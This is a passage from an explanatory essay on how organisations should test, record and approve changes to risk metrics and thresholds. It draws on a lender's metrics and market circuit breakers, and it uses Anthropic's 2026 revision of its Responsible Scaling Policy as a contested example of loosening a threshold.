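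Reviews that start only after complaints tend to loosen thresholds. With a threshold of 54.1 percent, the lender's approval metric produces about seven false alarms a year but misses a faulty file only about once every 55 years. Managers who judged the threshold from memory would recall many false alarms and no missed files, so they would see reason only to raise it.

### Testing a new metric on past incidents

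Before changing a metric, an organisation can calculate what the new version would have signalled in the past. The table applies three versions of the circuit-breaker rules to three well-known market falls.

| Date and largest fall in the Dow | 350 and 550 points | 10, 20 and 30 percent of the Dow | 7, 13 and 20 percent of the S&P 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 October 1987, 22.6% | Halt | Halt | Halt |
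| 27 October 1997, 7.2% | Halt | No halt | No halt |
| 6 May 2010, 9.2% | Halt | No halt | Halt |

The S&P 500 fell 6.9 percent that day in 1997, so the current rules would only just have left trading open. The table also shows why the organisation has to decide which past days were real exits before it runs the test. Someone who thinks the market needed a pause in 1997 will prefer the first column, and someone who thinks that day's halts did harm will prefer the last.

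Such a test assumes that events would have followed the same course under different rules. This assumption is doubtful for circuit breakers, because traders react to an approaching halt, but more reasonable for a metric that only the lender's analysts can see. The organisation should also try the new version on ordinary periods, since a threshold low enough to catch every past incident may raise alarms all year. It should set aside at least one incident for checking, in case the new version fits only the incidents its designers looked at.

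### Running the old and new versions together

Suppose the lender discovers that staff have been refinancing loans to hide late payments, and it decides to count refinanced loans of this kind as late. If it simply switched to the new definition, the rate would jump from 5 to 8 percent, and nobody could tell how much of the increase was new. Recalculating earlier years would separate the two effects:

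| Loans made in | Old metric | New metric |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 5.1% | 5.3% |
| 2023 | 5.0% | 6.4% |
| 2024 | 5.0% | 8.0% |

The borrowers' problems had been growing since 2023, when the true rate first passed the 6 percent limit, but the old metric showed no change.

If an organisation never collected the data needed to recalculate past values, it has to run both versions of the metric for a while. A few months may be enough for a daily measure such as the approval share. The late-payment rate needs more than a year, because each loan takes twelve months to produce a result. Someone should investigate every case where only one version crosses its threshold, because these cases are the most informative. While both versions are running, it is safest to respond when either crosses its threshold, although this will produce more false alarms.

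### Keeping a record of versions

Each stored value should be labelled with the version of the metric that produced it. The record for each version should include its exact definition, data source, population, period and threshold, who proposed and approved it, why, and how it performed on past incidents. An auditor can then recalculate an old value and check that it matches the stored one. An auditor could check a boundary built with the method of Christensen and colleagues in the same way if the record also includes the budget for wrongful exclusions.

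The record should also include rejected versions. The fracture software, for example, has to find at least 90 percent of fractures. On a test with 300 fractures, a version that really finds only 88 percent has about a 16 percent chance of passing. If the manufacturer tries six equally weak versions on separate tests of that size, the chance that at least one passes is about 66 percent. A record of only the successful version would make it look as though the software had passed at the first attempt.

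### A higher bar for loosening

Managers soon hear complaints when a threshold is too strict, but when it is too loose they may never learn that the system has left its limits. This is a good reason to let managers tighten a threshold immediately, with a review afterwards, but to require more before they loosen one.

For the lender, the higher bar might be:

- The proposal includes a test on past incidents and names any that the new version would have missed.
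- Someone who does not benefit from more lending has to approve it.
- The change takes effect after 90 days and never applies to loans already made.
- Reviewers compare the new limit with the original one as well as with the current one.

The last condition stops a series of small changes from adding up unnoticed. If the lender raises its limit by half a percentage point a year, the limit goes from 6 to 8 percent in four years.

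It is not always obvious whether a change loosens or tightens a metric. The lender could keep its 6 percent limit but exclude seasonal workers from the count, or give staff ten weeks to respond instead of ten days. Either change would allow more harm. The 2013 circuit breakers combined a lower threshold with shorter halts, so they responded sooner but less forcefully. A practical test is to treat a change as loosening if, on past incidents, the new version would have signalled fewer exits, signalled them later or led to a weaker response.

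Loosening a limit is sometimes right. The 1998 circuit breakers were far looser than the ones they replaced, and few people would want trading to stop today whenever the Dow fell 350 points. Tightening a limit can also hurt people, for instance when a lower limit on late payments leads the lender to decline more applicants who would have repaid. The higher bar should therefore slow a change and expose it to criticism without making it impossible.

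### Independent challenge

Requiring a separate approver works only if that person can say no. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) examines how companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models should divide responsibility for risk. The Code separates it into oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. Under the Code, the people responsible should also have enough staff, money, computing power and access to information.

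At the lender, the board could oversee the risk, while the chief credit officer makes the daily decisions about it and answers for them. A separate team would calculate the metrics, and internal auditors would check whether the arrangement worked. The chief credit officer could propose a looser limit on late payments but not approve it. This division matters most for metrics that staff can influence, because someone who both produces a number and answers for it has more reason to want it to look good.

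All these people still work for the lender. They may share its view of what counts as a serious problem, and their pay may depend on its profits. The lender could also invite outsiders, such as a consumer organisation, to comment before it loosens a limit that protects applicants. Amsterdam's experience suggests that the lender should state beforehand what happens if they object. Advice that an organisation can ignore without explanation is a weak check, but letting any outsider block any change could leave a bad metric in place for years.

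### Changing a threshold after coming close to it

An organisation has the strongest incentive to change a threshold when it is about to cross it. By then it has also learned the most about whether the threshold makes sense, so outsiders may not be able to tell whether a change is justified or merely convenient.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is a contested example. The policy, first published in 2023, set capability thresholds for the company's AI models. Anthropic committed to have stronger safeguards in place when a model reached a threshold, and to pause if it could not. Version 3.0, a comprehensive rewrite, took effect on 24 February 2026 and dropped the pledge to pause whenever safeguards were inadequate. Semafor (2026) reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over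 a competitor. The new policy relies instead on published safety roadmaps and regular risk reports.

Anthropic's main stated reason was competition. If one developer stops to improve its safeguards while others continue, the least careful companies may set the pace, and the world may be less safe. Anthropic also argued that tests often can't show clearly whether a model has crossed a threshold, and that a single company may be unable to provide the strongest safeguards without help from governments or the rest of the industry.

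These are serious arguments. A threshold is of little use if nobody can tell when a model has reached it, and a company that stops alone may reduce the total risk very little. Outsiders could also learn more from regular reports than from a statement that a model is below the threshold. The idea was not entirely new, since the previous version already said that Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if a competitor passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards and so created a serious risk to the world.

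The timing is the main reason for suspicion. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 earlier that month, it said it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had reached the next thresholds. Competition between AI developers was foreseeable in 2023, so critics can reasonably ask why it became a reason to drop the pledge only when the pledge might soon have become burdensome. A commitment that lapses under competitive pressure also offers the least protection when the pressure to cut corners is greatest, and Anthropic itself judges whether it has a significant lead.

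A smaller, earlier change raises the same question. In May 2025, about a week before it released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards, Anthropic narrowed the range of attackers those safeguards had to withstand, excluding some employees with privileged access. It may be unrealistic to expect a company to stop such insiders, but Anthropic could have said so when it wrote the requirement.

Anthropic would have met some of the lender's stricter requirements. It published the new policy, explained its reasons and kept earlier versions available, so anyone can compare them. Under the previous policy, the board had to approve changes in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company. But no regulator or other outside body had to agree. The exchanges also wanted to loosen their thresholds after the halts of October 1997, and they had a commercial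 interest in keeping markets open, but they had to submit their proposal to the SEC and wait almost six months before the new rules applied.

No regulator needs to approve the lender's limits either, but the lender may have accepted a similar constraint in its own funding. Banks and investors that finance consumer lenders often write a limit on late payments into the contract. A lender that approaches the limit can ask them to waive it, and sometimes they should agree. They will examine the reasons first, because their money is at risk, and they can refuse. Declined applicants have no contract with the lender, so to protect the promise of equal chances in the same way, the lender would have to give someone else the right to refuse a waiver on their behalf.
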